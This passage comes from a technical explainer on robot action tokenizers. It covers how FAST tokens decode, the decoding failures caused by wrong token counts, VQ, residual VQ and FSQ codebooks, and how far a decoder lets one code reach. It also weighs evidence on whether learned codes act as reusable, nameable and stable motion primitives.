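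Losing all of C blurs the gripper's switch but doesn't affect the joint, while losing just one zero near the beginning ruins both. In the thread that kiddyna started, Physical Intelligence told another user that padding is an option, because the early tokens are often good even when later ones are wrong. But it declined to add padding to the released file, because an occasional bad prediction "can send your robot flying".

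The strict check can also miss errors, because it counts the integers without checking their positions. The string (6) B C (0) has eight integers, so it passes, but it decodes to the same wrong movement as the last row of the table.

The LeRobot code may contain such a misplacement. *Support for PI0+FAST (#921)* pads each command with zeros up to a configured maximum number of dimensions before encoding training data, but decodes with the robot's own number. If a seven-dimensional robot ran with a maximum of 32, the slowest wave of the first dimension would be at position 32 of the row, and the decoder would place it at k = 4 in the fifth dimension. The strict check would reject such a row for its length, but the lenient decoder cuts it and passes the result on.

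Lee and colleagues prevent invalid strings during generation instead. They treat each token as a coin worth the number of integers it contains, and the coins must add up to exactly H × D within a limited number of tokens. Before deployment, they compute a table of which remaining amounts can be reached with a given number of tokens. At each step, the policy may choose only tokens that keep the exact total reachable.

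Suppose each token in the example stands for 1, 2 or 4 integers and the limit is three tokens. After A, two tokens must supply the remaining six integers. The next token may stand for 2 or 4 integers, but not 1, because no single token could supply the remaining five. With this rule, every string decodes and generation time has an upper bound, which Lee and colleagues wanted for robots that keep moving while the policy computes. The values can still end up in the wrong cells even when the count is right. For example, a limit of four tokens allows (6) B C (0).

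Liu and colleagues point out that padding, truncation, rejection and constrained decoding each change the interface between policy and tokenizer. With truncation, for example, tokens generated after the table is full have no effect on the movement. A token's probability also depends on which other tokens were forbidden at that step if the robot uses constrained decoding. Anyone interpreting a FAST token therefore needs to know which decoder the robot used.

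### What the token does determine

Within a valid string, a FAST token has an exact meaning once its prefix is known. The prefix fixes n, and n gives each integer in the token a frequency and a joint. The token then amounts to a set of triples (k, d, v), where v is the integer itself. For joint d, the token contributes the curve

c_d(t) = Σ s_k · (v / 10) · cos(π(2t + 1)k / 2H)

with the sum running over the token's triples for that joint. The inverse DCT only adds waves together, so the contributions of all the tokens add up to the decoded chunk. In the example:

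| Token | Triples (frequency, dimension, integer) | Added to the joint | Added to the gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, joint, 6), (0, gripper, 0) | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| B | (1, joint, −4), (1, gripper, −18) | −0.26, −0.11, 0.11, 0.26 | −1.18, −0.49, 0.49, 1.18 |
| C | (2, joint, 0), (2, gripper, 0), (3, joint, 0), (3, gripper, 8) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.22, −0.52, 0.52, −0.22 |

Multiplying a curve by half the distance between the joint's two percentiles converts it into physical units. The midpoint between those percentiles is added once for the whole chunk and is not part of any token's curve.

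The prefix affects a token's curve only through n, the number of integers in the prefix. Two prefixes with entirely different movements but the same n give the next token the same curve, and later tokens cannot alter it. The decoder's dependence on context is therefore quite mild, and one can compute every token's contribution exactly from the string without running the policy. Finding out what the policy would have generated after a different token requires an experiment on the running policy.

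A token containing only zeros contributes a flat line, but deleting it would shift all the later values.

### Are early tokens coarse motion and late tokens detail?

In the same reply in kiddyna's thread, Physical Intelligence wrote that the first tokens "dominate the overall shape" of the output, and both versions of the OAT paper describe FAST's order in similar terms. This is correct for the joint in the example, because A and B contain its whole decoded path and C adds nothing. It is also correct for the arm's net movement when commands are small displacements, since that movement depends only on the constant wave.

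The gripper fits the description less well. After A and B, its commands are [−1.18, −0.49, 0.49, 1.18], a gradual ramp. C turns this ramp into an abrupt switch. At the two timesteps on either side of the switch, B adds 0.49 to the command's magnitude and C adds 0.52, so the late token contributes as much there as the early one.

The same happens in longer chunks. If the gripper command switches from −1 to 1 halfway through a 50-timestep chunk, the DCT has 25 nonzero coefficients, one at each odd frequency. The smallest has magnitude 0.2, or 2 after scaling, so none of them round to zero. The slowest wave accounts for 81% of the sum of squared coefficients over the whole chunk, but at the last timestep before the switch, each of the 25 waves contributes exactly −0.04 to the command of −1. If a lenient decoder filled the upper half of the frequencies with zeros, the command at that timestep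 would be −0.48.

How much this matters depends on the gripper. A gripper that closes when the command crosses zero would behave the same way in this example, while one that follows the command continuously would already be partly closed before the switch. Pertsch and colleagues write that high frequencies reflect sharp jumps. In manipulation, these jumps often occur when the robot grasps or releases an object.

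The common reading therefore holds for smooth joints and for the average error over a chunk, but a late token can encode the timing of a grasp. "Early" refers only to the order in which tokens are generated. A is the first token, but it sets the average over all four timesteps, so it describes the end of the movement as much as the start.

Besides influencing coarse motion, early tokens affect where later values go, because the number of integers in each token helps determine the position of every value after it. If the first token has the wrong number of integers, every later value can end up at the wrong joint, even when the first token's own value is correct.

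## How do learned tokenizers turn a movement into codes?

A learned tokenizer uses two neural networks trained on demonstrations, an encoder and a decoder, whereas FAST describes every movement with the same fixed cosine waves. The encoder compresses an action chunk into one or more latent vectors, which are short lists of numbers with no preset meaning. The tokenizer then replaces each latent vector with the closest entry, or code, in a finite list called the codebook. The decoder turns the chosen codes back into an action chunk. The policy's tokens are each code's number in the codebook, and these are what it learns to predict.

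Most of these tokenizers use the same number of codes for every chunk of a given length. This avoids two of FAST's difficulties, because each code has a fixed position in the string and every string of the right length decodes to a chunk of the right shape. But the effect of a learned code depends on a trained network, whereas a FAST token's curve can be calculated from a formula.

### The codebook and the training loss

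Suppose the encoder produces L latent vectors z₁, …, z_L, and the codebook holds K entries e₁, …, e_K. Vector quantization (VQ) picks the entry at the smallest distance from each latent vector:

c_l = the k that minimizes ‖z_l − e_k‖

The numbers c₁, …, c_L are the tokens. The decoder receives only the entries they index, so two chunks with the same tokens decode to the same movement.

Many action tokenizers still follow the training method of *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017). For an action chunk A and its reconstruction Â, the loss is

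‖A − Â‖² + ‖sg(z) − e‖² + β‖z − sg(e)‖²

where e is the entry nearest to z, and sg ("stop-gradient") tells the training procedure to treat a value as a constant. The reconstruction term, ‖A − Â‖², trains the encoder and decoder to reproduce the chunk. The codebook term, ‖sg(z) − e‖², moves the chosen entry towards the encoder's output. The commitment term, β‖z − sg(e)‖², moves the encoder's output towards the entry. If the encoder outputs 0.9 and the nearest entry is 1, the codebook term lowers the entry and the commitment term raises the output.

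A tiny change in z usually leaves the chosen entry the same, so the gradient through the lookup is zero almost everywhere, and the reconstruction error could not train the encoder. The 2017 method therefore copies the gradient from the decoder's input to the encoder's output, as if the lookup had not happened.

*Behavior Generation with Latent Actions* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (Zhuang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) both replace the codebook term with a moving average, which keeps each entry near the latent vectors recently assigned to it. The first paper sets β to 1 and the second sets it to 0.02. The second also resets entries that are no longer used, because an entry that is never the nearest one gets no training.

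This loss rewards only the accuracy of the whole chunk, not whether a code stands for one joint, one moment or one recognizable motion. That accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a robot will perform. In *Beyond Reconstruction*, Chen and colleagues compared 22 learned tokenizers and found that policies needed a reasonably low reconstruction error to succeed, but lowering it further did not reliably help. Among the tokenizers that code in successive levels, a higher error even tended to go with more success on three Robomimic tasks (rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.50).

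### Residual vector quantization

With one codebook of K entries, a tokenizer can distinguish only K latent vectors. Residual VQ gets more precision by using several codebooks in turn, each of which codes what the last one left over. Starting from r₀ = z, level i picks the entry in its codebook nearest to r_{i−1} and subtracts it:

r_i = r_{i−1} − (the entry chosen at level i)

The decoder receives the sum of the chosen entries. Here is an example with latent vectors of two numbers and two codebooks of four entries:

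| Level | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Q | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0) | (0, −0.5) |

Suppose the encoder outputs (0.9, 0.4). The nearest entry at level P is P1, which leaves a remainder of (−0.1, 0.4). The level Q entry nearest to that remainder is Q2, which leaves (−0.1, −0.1). The tokens are therefore 1 and 2, and the decoder receives P1 + Q2 = (1, 0.5). Adding Q2 reduces the distance to the encoder's output from 0.41 to 0.14. The two levels store eight entries in total, which give 16 combinations.

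Q2 is useful here only because it follows P1. If a policy mistakenly predicted P2 and then Q2, the sum would be (0, 1.5), which is 1.42 away from the encoder's output. P2 alone would be closer, at 1.08, and the best correction after P2 would be Q1. A later residual code therefore can't be interpreted without the codes before it.

Lee, Wang and colleagues built VQ-BeT, a policy that uses two residual levels of codes, which they call primary and secondary. They expect the primary codes to capture coarse differences between actions. To check this, they decoded 12 primary codes from a simulated block-pushing task, then all 144 combinations of primary and secondary codes. The primary codes were spread widely over the range of actions, and the combinations formed finer clusters around them. However, each action in that task was one timestep long and had only two dimensions, so this result is weak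 evidence about longer chunks.

Lee, Wang and colleagues also enlarged both codebooks from 16 to 256 entries on a simulated kitchen benchmark. The policy's accuracy at predicting the full combination fell to about 8% of its original level, while its accuracy on the primary code stayed at about 80%. The robot still completed 3.61 of four goals on average, compared with 3.78 before. They suggest that the policy was relying mainly on the primary codes, but other explanations are possible. Many of the 65,536 combinations probably decode to nearly the same action. VQ-BeT also adds a continuous correction, predicted from the observation, which could compensate for a wrong secondary code.

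Residual codes can also be unstable. *ActionCodec* reports that standard residual VQ often lowers the share of tokens that stay the same between adjacent chunks to below 20%. It first trains a single codebook for stability, then freezes that codebook and the encoder and adds residual codebooks that only reduce the remaining error.

A token's number is also ambiguous without its level. In the example, token 2 means (0, 1) at level P and (0, 0.5) at level Q. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *CAP* that policies commonly use one classifier for all levels and treat the numbers as unrelated labels. Their policy instead outputs a vector and gives each token a higher probability the closer its code is to that vector.

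With a VQ tokenizer that had separate codebooks, this raised success on LIBERO from 51.4% to 74.2% without any change to the tokenizer, where the lower figure is for the better of two ordinary classifiers. But on RoboTwin, a simulated two-arm benchmark, success with a shared residual codebook fell from 72.3% to 59.3%. The gains elsewhere still suggest that distances between codes carry information about actions that is missing from the token numbers.

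### Finite scalar quantization

Finite scalar quantization (FSQ) is the learned method that Pertsch and colleagues compared with FAST. It reduces the latent vector to a few coordinates and rounds each one to a small set of values, so it needs no stored codebook (Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues, *Finite Scalar Quantization*, 2023). To round a coordinate x to one of five levels, one can compute 2 · tanh(x), which lies between −2 and 2, and take the nearest integer. If x = 0.6, 2 · tanh(x) is about 1.07, which rounds to 1.

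Each combination of rounded values is one code. *QueST* (Mete, Xue and colleagues, 2024) uses four coordinates with 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels, which gives 8 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1,000 codes. FSQ needs no codebook or commitment term, and it avoids the problem of many entries going unused in a learned codebook. On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, QueST succeeded in 88.6% of episodes with FSQ and 81.2% with a VQ codebook of nearly the same size.

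FSQ codes lie on a grid, so changing one coordinate by one level gives the decoder a similar input. This resembles moving to the next bin under binning, but the encoder learns what each coordinate represents, so a one-level change may affect several joints at once.

### How far one code reaches

The decoder's architecture limits which timesteps a code can affect. VQ-BeT compresses the whole chunk into a single latent vector, and both residual codes describe that vector, so each code can change every joint at every timestep. In four of the seven settings that Lee, Wang and colleagues list, however, the chunk is only one timestep long. Mete and colleagues tried longer chunks on LIBERO and found that VQ-BeT did best with five timesteps and about 14% worse with 32. They attribute the drop to extreme compression. VQ-BeT had 1,024 possible code combinations for all 32 timesteps, while QueST, with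 eight codes, had 1,000⁸.

QueST encodes a 32-timestep chunk of movement as eight codes. Each code corresponds only loosely to four timesteps, because it can also depend on earlier movement in the chunk. The encoder first applies convolutions, layers in which each output depends on a small window of neighbouring inputs, and then self-attention, which lets positions draw on one another directly. Both steps are causal, so a code never depends on later movement. If a circle and an S-shaped curve start with the same half-circle, they get the same codes for that half.

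In the decoder, by contrast, each timestep attends to all eight codes, so any one code can change all 32 timesteps. The first code depends only on the beginning of the movement, but it can affect the end. Two movements that share their first codes can also decode to slightly different beginnings, because their later codes differ. Mete and colleagues chose this design because they believe "individual codes do not represent anything meaningful" and that only a sequence of codes describes a motion.

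Zhao, Leggiero and colleagues (2026) built *VQActFlow* for robots with many tasks. It has a codebook of 512 entries and uses one code for every four timesteps. Its decoder is convolutional, so each timestep depends only on a few neighbouring codes, and each code affects only nearby timesteps.

The reach follows from the layers. Suppose a decoder of this type doubles the number of positions twice, by repeating each one, and applies a convolution with a window of three after each doubling. The positions that one code can affect grow as follows:

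| Step | Positions affected |
|---|---|
| One code | 1 |
| First doubling | 2 |
| Convolution, window of 3 | 4 |
| Second doubling | 8 |
| Convolution, window of 3 | 10 |

A convolution with a window of w adds w − 1 positions, and each doubling multiplies the total by two. In general,

reach = F + Σ (w_i − 1) · m_i

where F is the number of timesteps per code, w_i is the window of convolution i, and m_i is the number of timesteps that each position covers at that layer. Here the reach is 4 + 2 · 2 + 2 · 1 = 10. One more convolution before the first doubling, where each position covers four timesteps, would add 2 · 4 = 8 and bring the reach to 18. Convolutions near the codes therefore widen the reach more than convolutions near the output.

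In a chunk of 32 timesteps, changing one code in the ten-timestep decoder leaves at least 22 timesteps unchanged. The code shares each timestep it can affect with one or two neighbouring codes, except near the ends of the chunk. The formula gives only an upper limit on how many timesteps a code can affect, and in the trained decoder the code may barely affect the outer ones. It also assumes that no layer averages over the whole chunk, as some normalization layers do. Such a layer would let every code affect every timestep.

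A similar calculation is possible with QueST's actual encoder settings. Its convolutions have windows of 5, 3 and 3, and the first two each halve the number of positions. A mirrored decoder would use transposed convolutions, which lengthen the sequence and mix neighbouring positions in one step. If a code affects r positions before such a layer, it affects s(r − 1) + w positions after it, where w is the layer's window and s is the factor by which it lengthens the sequence. With windows of 3, 3 and 5 and factors of 1, 2 and 2, the number of positions one code affects grows from 1 to 3, then 7, then 17. One code could therefore affect 17 of the 32 timesteps, although each code corresponds to only four.

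Mete and colleagues tested a mirrored decoder, which scored 86.3% on LIBERO-90, compared with 88.6% for the version with full attention. The gap was much larger when the policy had to learn new tasks from five demonstrations each, at 45.4% against 68.8%. This suggests that limiting each code's reach hurts performance, but the test may not isolate that effect. If the mirrored decoder also copied the encoder's self-attention layers, its codes could still influence one another across everything those layers connect.

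A tokenizer that uses convolutions can still lack temporal locality. *Beyond Reconstruction* (Chen and colleagues) combines the two-dimensional convolutional backbone of VQ-VLA (Wang and colleagues, 2025) with residual VQ in several of its tokenizers. In *CAP*, residual VQ codes a single latent vector level by level. In a tokenizer built that way, every code describes the whole chunk, however narrow the convolutions are. Temporal locality requires separate codes for separate stretches of time and a decoder that keeps them separate.

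A VQActFlow code acts for only a short time, but it can move the whole arm because each position in an ordinary temporal convolution mixes features from all the joints.

### Why a code has no fixed effect

A learned decoder is nonlinear, so its codes, unlike FAST's tokens, don't have separate contributions that add up. Suppose that, in the residual example above, the decoder receives a vector (u, v) and outputs one command, tanh(u + v). Adding Q2 to two different primary codes gives:

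| Primary code | Command without Q2 | Command with Q2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.762 | 0.905 | 0.14 |
| P3 | −0.762 | −0.462 | 0.30 |

The same secondary code has twice the effect after P3. A network with more layers can reverse the direction of the change. This problem also affects plain VQ and FSQ, because their decoders are nonlinear too. It is separate from the problem in residual VQ, where the encoder chooses each code to correct the earlier ones.

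A convolutional decoder limits how many other codes can influence a code's effect. In the ten-timestep example, a code shares timesteps with at most two codes on each side, so its effect can depend on at most four others. With full attention, a code's effect can depend on all the others.

Training constrains these interactions only for combinations of codes that the encoder produces from demonstrations. Chen and colleagues found that policies routinely generate other combinations. The usual losses don't limit how far the resulting movement can be from the right one, so a code that has a small, sensible effect in familiar combinations could have a large effect in a new one.

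Some decoders also use information from outside the string. The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a VLA that replaces FAST with a residual VQ tokenizer, whose decoder receives the observed state along with the codes. The same codes can therefore produce different action chunks in different states. When Mete and colleagues gave QueST's decoder the observation, success on LIBERO-90 fell from 88.6% to 81.9%. They suspect that the decoder came to rely on the observation, which made the codes less informative. The *Wall-OSS-0.5* tokenizer may have less of this problem because it has additional training objectives, such as matching its latent vectors to visual features.

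### Merging codes along time

*PRISE* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) combines learned codes with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which FAST also uses. PRISE first gives each timestep one code. BPE then merges frequent runs of codes into longer tokens, which the policy uses as skills.

Suppose six timesteps have the codes 5, 5, 5, 2, 2, 7, and the vocabulary contains the merges (5, 5, 5) and (2, 2). The movement becomes three tokens, which last three, two and one timesteps. Each token covers an unbroken stretch of time because adjacent codes come from adjacent timesteps. FAST's merges across joints produce tokens with no such time span.

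PRISE tokens share a weakness with FAST tokens. Where each token starts depends on the lengths of the tokens before it, so replacing a three-timestep PRISE token with a two-timestep one moves everything after it one timestep earlier. This error affects only timing and cannot send a value meant for one joint to another. According to Mete and colleagues, a PRISE code represents an observation and an action together, so the same code may stand for different commands in different scenes.

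Mete and colleagues argue that BPE handles unseen sequences poorly. On unseen LIBERO tasks with five demonstrations each, QueST beat every other method tested, including PRISE, by at least 14 percentage points. But QueST and PRISE differ in much more than the merging step, so the result does not show that BPE caused PRISE's lower score.

### What followed the 2024 systems

VQ-BeT, QueST and PRISE all date from 2024. Researchers still use VQ-BeT. For example, *S2A2* (2026), which trains robots on sound as well as images, uses it to convert chunks of five actions into two levels of codes plus a continuous offset. Newer tokenizers are mostly for VLAs. VQ-VLA was an early example, and *FASTer* (2025) combined residual VQ with a transformer-based encoder and decoder. OAT, ActionPiece and ActionCodec2 go further and train the codes to have particular properties.

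The early learned tokenizers for VLAs did not match FAST. *ActionCodec* compared several tokenizers on LIBERO using the same family of vision-language models. VQ-VLA's tokenizer reached about 60% and MiniVLA's 82.6%, while FAST reached 90.6%. *ActionCodec*'s own tokenizer scored between 92.3% and 95.5%, depending on model size.

Results for the same system can differ widely between studies. On LIBERO-90, Mete and colleagues tuned VQ-BeT and measured a success rate of roughly 80%, while Zhao and colleagues measured 23.0%. Zhao and colleagues gave every policy the same image and text encoders and the same number of training steps, which may not have suited VQ-BeT. A learned tokenizer's low score may therefore be due more to the policy and training around it than to its codes.

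## Are learned action codes units of motion?

Researchers often describe the codes of a learned tokenizer as motion primitives, short, reusable units of movement such as "reach forward" or "close the gripper". *ROBOCODE* (Peng, Amarsaikhan and Soltani, 2026) calls its codebook entries reusable action primitives, and *CoBoVLA* (Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal, 2026) states that its "action codes are readable". *LexiconVLA* (2026), however, notes that ordinary action tokenizers lack explicit alignment to recurring atomic actions.

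The nonlinear decoders described above allow a code's effect to change with its neighbours, but that change could be small in a particular trained tokenizer. A nonlinear decoder therefore isn't enough to determine whether the codes are units of motion.

### What the claim requires

A codebook of motion primitives needs four properties, and it can have some of them without the others.

- **Consistency:** a code decodes to a similar movement whatever codes surround it.
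- **Reuse:** several tasks use the code. A code that appears only when the robot turns on a stove may describe that task and nothing more general.
- **Nameability:** a person can describe the code well enough for someone else to predict the movement.
- **Stability:** a code with about the same meaning appears again when someone retrains the tokenizer from a different random seed. Otherwise the unit belongs to one training run.

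A secondary residual code that makes small corrections could appear in every task and still have no useful name, while a code for one unusual twist of the wrist could be easy to name but appear in only one task.

### How researchers examine codes

The direct test of consistency is to decode a string of codes twice, once with the code of interest and once with a reference code in its place, and take the difference Δ between the two movements. Repeating this with many surrounding strings gives many differences. One simple way to score them is

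consistency = ‖mean of Δ‖² / mean of ‖Δ‖²

The score is 1 if the swap always changes the movement in the same way, and 0 if the changes cancel out. In the residual example above, adding Q2 raised the command by 0.14 after P1 and by 0.30 after P3, which gives a score of about 0.9. Changes of 0.14 and −0.14 would score 0.

A more common method is to run the encoder over the demonstrations, collect every segment that received a given code, and look for what the segments have in common. This is easy with real data, but averaging the segments can mislead. If half move left and half move right, the average movement is close to zero.

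Researchers measure reuse by counting the tasks in which a code or short run of codes appears. To connect codes with language, they train a classifier to predict the verb in the robot's instruction from the codes.

Verb prediction and reuse favor nearly opposite properties in a code. The verb in "put the corn into the pot" labels a whole episode, in which the arm reaches, grasps, lifts, carries and releases. A good "reach forward" code would appear in episodes labeled with many different verbs, so it would predict none of them well. Verbs can also be too broad, and *LexiconVLA* points out that labels like "open" group mechanically distinct motions.

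### A dictionary of codes

The most detailed favourable evidence comes from CoBoVLA, a small VLA in which a planner predicts a chain of action codes and a separate network, the actor, turns them into motor commands. Its tokenizer cuts each demonstration into segments of 6 to 192 timesteps, rather than fixed-length chunks, and gives each segment two residual codes, each from a codebook of 32 entries.

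Arora and colleagues place the cuts to describe each demonstration in the fewest bits. Every segment needs 5 bits for its second-level code (log₂ 32), about 7.5 bits for its duration (log₂ 187, for the 187 allowed lengths) and a variable number for its first-level code. An extra cut is therefore worthwhile only if it shortens the description of the movement itself by at least 12.5 bits. The procedure alternates for eight rounds between recutting the demonstrations and retraining the encoder and decoder. A first-level code takes fewer bits if it often follows the previous code in the same task, so the method favours repetition within a task but not across tasks.

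After training the codebook on 1,693 LIBERO demonstrations, Arora and colleagues compiled a dictionary of the 32 first-level codes. It covers the segments from LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten tasks in shared kitchen scenes. These are eight of the entries, with the average total hand movement in normalized units:

| Code | Segments | Gripper | Forward | Sideways | Up | Tasks using it | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
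| 25 | 279 | open | +10.6 | +2.0 | −1.1 | 7 | reach forward |
| 7 | 247 | open | −2.6 | −0.4 | −12.4 | 9 | descend |
| 27 | 117 | closes | −3.0 | +1.7 | −6.0 | 9 | close the gripper |
| 0 | 168 | closed | +0.4 | 0.0 | +7.4 | 8 | lift |
| 18 | 233 | closed | +7.7 | −4.3 | +10.6 | 6 | carry forward and up |
| 30 | 80 | opens | +0.3 | +0.2 | +1.1 | 8 | open the gripper |
| 20 | 261 | open | +0.2 | +0.4 | +1.5 | 10 | little net movement |
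| 13 | 30 | closed | −5.1 | +8.9 | +1.2 | 1 | carry back and sideways |

Many of these entries are easy to interpret, although no one labelled them during training. Pick-and-place demonstrations typically begin with code 25 and then code 7, so the arm reaches forward and descends. The demonstrations differ mainly in how the arm carries and places the object.

Half of the 32 codes appear in at least seven of the ten tasks. Arora and colleagues also measured how often short sequences of codes were reused across tasks in held-out demonstrations, after merging repeated codes. They found that 96% of pairs of consecutive codes and 74% of triples also occurred in another task. For a codebook of the same size trained on segments cut wherever the gripper opened or closed, the figures were 72% and 35%.

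The figure for pairs is weak evidence by itself. With repeats merged, 32 codes can form only 992 different pairs, and the demonstrations contain many thousands, so considerable overlap would occur by chance. The 74% figure for triples is more informative because about 31,000 triples are possible. Counting the tasks in which a code appears also tends to overstate how widely it is shared. Code 29 appears in seven tasks, but only one of them, placing a wine bottle on the cabinet, accounts for 15% or more of its segments. The tasks also share scenes, so their approach movements should look alike anyway.

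The chains can also help identify the task. When Arora and colleagues compared the chain that the planner followed with the demonstration chains of all ten tasks, the closest match was the correct task in 93.7% of successful episodes. This supports reading whole chains, but the matching would work just as well if the individual codes were arbitrary numbers with no nameable meaning.

### What the names leave out

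A name in the dictionary can also be accurate but misleading. Code 27 is the only code that usually closes the gripper. It does so in 91% of its segments, or about 106 times. But seven of the ten tasks require the robot to pick something up, and LIBERO-Goal has 428 demonstrations. If these are spread roughly evenly over the tasks, about 300 of them contain at least one grasp, so code 27 covers perhaps a third of the closings.

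Most of the other grasps probably happen where one segment ends and the next begins. The tokenizer places a cut within three timesteps of 87% of gripper changes, so an open-gripper code followed by a closed-gripper code can represent a grasp without code 27. Searching a chain for code 27 would find real grasps but miss most of them. The two codes that open the gripper, which together cover 119 segments, have the same problem.

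The names also don't identify codes uniquely. The dictionary describes the motion of nine codes as "down", and four of those keep the gripper open throughout most of their segments. These four differ mainly in distance, from 4.1 to 12.4 units. Six other codes, which cover about a quarter of all segments, show little average movement in any direction and usually no gripper change. Some may be pauses or fine adjustments. Others may be rotations, which the dictionary doesn't list, or movements in different directions that cancel in the average.

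The evidence that each code consistently stands for the same motion is incomplete. The dictionary reports how often code 27 closes the gripper, but it gives only averages for the direction of movement. It also describes the movements that the encoder assigned to each code in demonstrations, but at run time CoBoVLA's actor receives camera images and the robot's state as well as the codes, so a code won't necessarily produce its average movement.

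### Visual evidence from other tokenizers

Earlier support for the claim was mostly visual. For QueST, Mete and colleagues plotted movements from 11 LIBERO-90 tasks, drawn from four groups of similar tasks, using t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a two-dimensional map. Movements of the same kind (approaching, picking or placing) fell near one another even when they came from different tasks, although the tokenizer had never received task labels.

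Each point on that map combines all the codes of a chunk, so the map is evidence of shared structure in sequences of codes. It provides no evidence about single codes, which Mete and colleagues themselves consider meaningless in isolation. A map of the raw motor commands would probably show some of the same grouping, because arms make similar movements when they approach different objects.

The plot of VQ-BeT's decoded codes by Lee, Wang and colleagues, described above, shows primary codes one at a time and comes close to a direct test of consistency. But a code that stands for a single two-dimensional command represents much less motion than a unit such as "reach forward".

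ROBOCODE covers longer movements, using 32 codes to represent 16-timestep chunks from five simulated tasks. Its codes aren't strictly tokens, because every chunk activates many of them to different degrees and the decoder receives their weighted sum. Peng and colleagues display the three chunks that most strongly activate each of four codes. In the chunks for code 3, the commands change greatly in the first half and stay nearly constant after that, while in those for code 1 they fluctuate rapidly throughout.

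The three examples for each code resemble one another, but they were chosen as the most extreme cases, and a typical chunk mixes several codes. The descriptions concern the shape of the curves and don't identify acts such as reaching or grasping. Peng and colleagues found that reuse across tasks varied by code. Code 15 was common in several tasks, while code 29 appeared mainly when the robot stacked cubes.

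### How much of the verb survives

*Lost in Reconstruction* tests the connection with language on BridgeV2, a dataset of real robot movements with instructions written by people. It uses 27,271 episodes and 17 verbs. A classifier tries to predict the verb Y from a representation X of the movement, and its performance on held-out episodes gives an estimate of the mutual information

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

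Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the verb before the classifier receives X, 2.72 bits, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The original, continuous movement reduced uncertainty about the verb by 1.26 bits. Binned, FAST and VQ tokens all reduced it by less, and the reduction was generally smaller with stronger compression.

The table gives results for some of these tokenizers. Bits per timestep is the number of tokens times log₂ of the vocabulary size, divided by the number of timesteps. Macro-F1 is the average of the verbs' individual F1 scores, so rare verbs count as much as common ones. SALT is the tokenizer that *Lost in Reconstruction* proposes.

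| Representation | Bits per timestep | Verb accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous movement | – | 58.0% | 53.0 |
| Binning, 256 bins | 56 | 50.7% | 43.1 |
| FAST, 1,024 tokens | 8.6 | 50.7% | 30.3 |
| Residual VQ | 7 | 54.5% | 37.3 |
| SALT | 7 | 58.7% | 39.1 |

In the binning row, macro-F1 falls by ten points, even though dividing the range of each action dimension into 256 bins hardly alters the movement. This is probably because the classifier receives token numbers as unrelated labels and has to learn that bin 100 is next to bin 101. The scores therefore measure how easily a classifier can recover the verb, and they understate the information in the tokens. Residual VQ and SALT can be compared more fairly because they have the same architecture and both produce seven tokens per chunk.

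A second analysis counts how often each code occurs with each verb, without using a classifier. In the ordinary VQ tokenizer, the codes most closely tied to one verb belonged to frequent verbs such as "put" and "sweep", and the rest were spread over many verbs. Guessing the most common verb for each combination of the first two residual codes identified the verb in 43.6% of held-out episodes. The corresponding figure for FAST was 35.0%, but always guessing "move" would be right about a third of the time, so a single FAST token carries almost no information about the verb.

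This is evidence that codes don't represent verbs, but only weak evidence that they don't represent motion primitives. CoBoVLA's "reach forward" code would also look diffuse in this analysis, because the robot reaches forward to put, move and take things.

SALT shows that a tokenizer can learn verb-like codes if it is trained to. During tokenizer training, a frozen language model reproduces the instruction from the codes of the whole episode, and its error is used to update the encoder and codebook. One learned code occurred with "flip" 98% of the time, and another with "turn" 74% of the time. The second code also occurred in episodes with the instruction "lever vertical to front", which describes the same action without the word "turn".

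Policies trained on SALT's codes succeeded in 71.9% of SimplerEnv episodes, compared with 42.7% for ordinary VQ codes. *Lost in Reconstruction* doesn't establish that the more readable codes caused the improvement.

### Do the same codes come back after retraining?

When a tokenizer is trained to reconstruct actions, several vocabularies may work equally well. Suppose a robot reaches in all directions equally often and its tokenizer has four codes for these reaches. One training run might place the codes at forward, right, back and left, and another at the four diagonals. Both reconstruct equally well, but forward reaches have their own code in the first run and are split between two codes in the second.

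The numbering of codes is arbitrary, so the usual way to compare two such runs is to pair each code in one run with a code in the other so that as many inputs as possible agree. In the example, the best pairing gives 50% agreement.

*Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (Jadhav, 2026) makes this comparison for the latent motion tokenizer of Moto, a robot policy that learns partly from video. The tokenizer encodes the change between two camera frames as eight codes from a codebook of 128, and a decoder reconstructs the later frame from the earlier one and the codes. Moto's codes therefore represent visual changes, and the policy has to learn separately how they relate to motor commands.

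Jadhav trained the tokenizer twice from different seeds and encoded the same 1,280 clips with both versions, which gave 10,240 tokens each. Both versions reconstructed the frames well, but after the best relabelling they agreed on only 4.1% of tokens, compared with 3.9% when the same tokens were paired at random. The random figure is higher than 1 in 128 because the search for the best relabelling also picks up chance matches. The adjusted Rand index, which measures whether pairs of inputs that share a code in one run also share one in the other, was 0.001, where 0 means chance and 1 means identical groupings.

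Jadhav gives several caveats. One run had trained for 150,000 steps and the other for 99,000, and the second had switched GPU types partway through. More importantly, the two runs' full sets of eight codes could carry the same information but divide it differently among the positions, which a comparison of single tokens would miss. Predicting each code of one run from all eight codes of the other would better test whether the full sets share a meaning. But comparing single tokens is the right test of whether each code is a unit, and Moto's codes fail it.

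The codes were unstable even within one trained tokenizer. Switching Moto's released tokenizer from 32-bit arithmetic to bf16, a less precise 16-bit format, changed 74% of its tokens. The same switch changed 2% in an untrained tokenizer. Training had evidently left many inputs close to the boundary between two codes, where a small rounding difference can change which code is nearest.

The 4.1% figure does not apply directly to tokenizers of motor commands, because camera frames contain lighting, objects and background, whereas an arm's commands may consist of only seven numbers. The gripper is usually either open or closed, so tokenizers from most training runs would probably separate those two states. There is no such natural boundary between a short descent and a long one, so the dividing point could easily differ between runs.

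CoBoVLA provides a partial test with motor commands. Arora and colleagues trained the codebook from three starting points, cutting the demonstrations into windows of 16, 32 or 64 timesteps before the first round:

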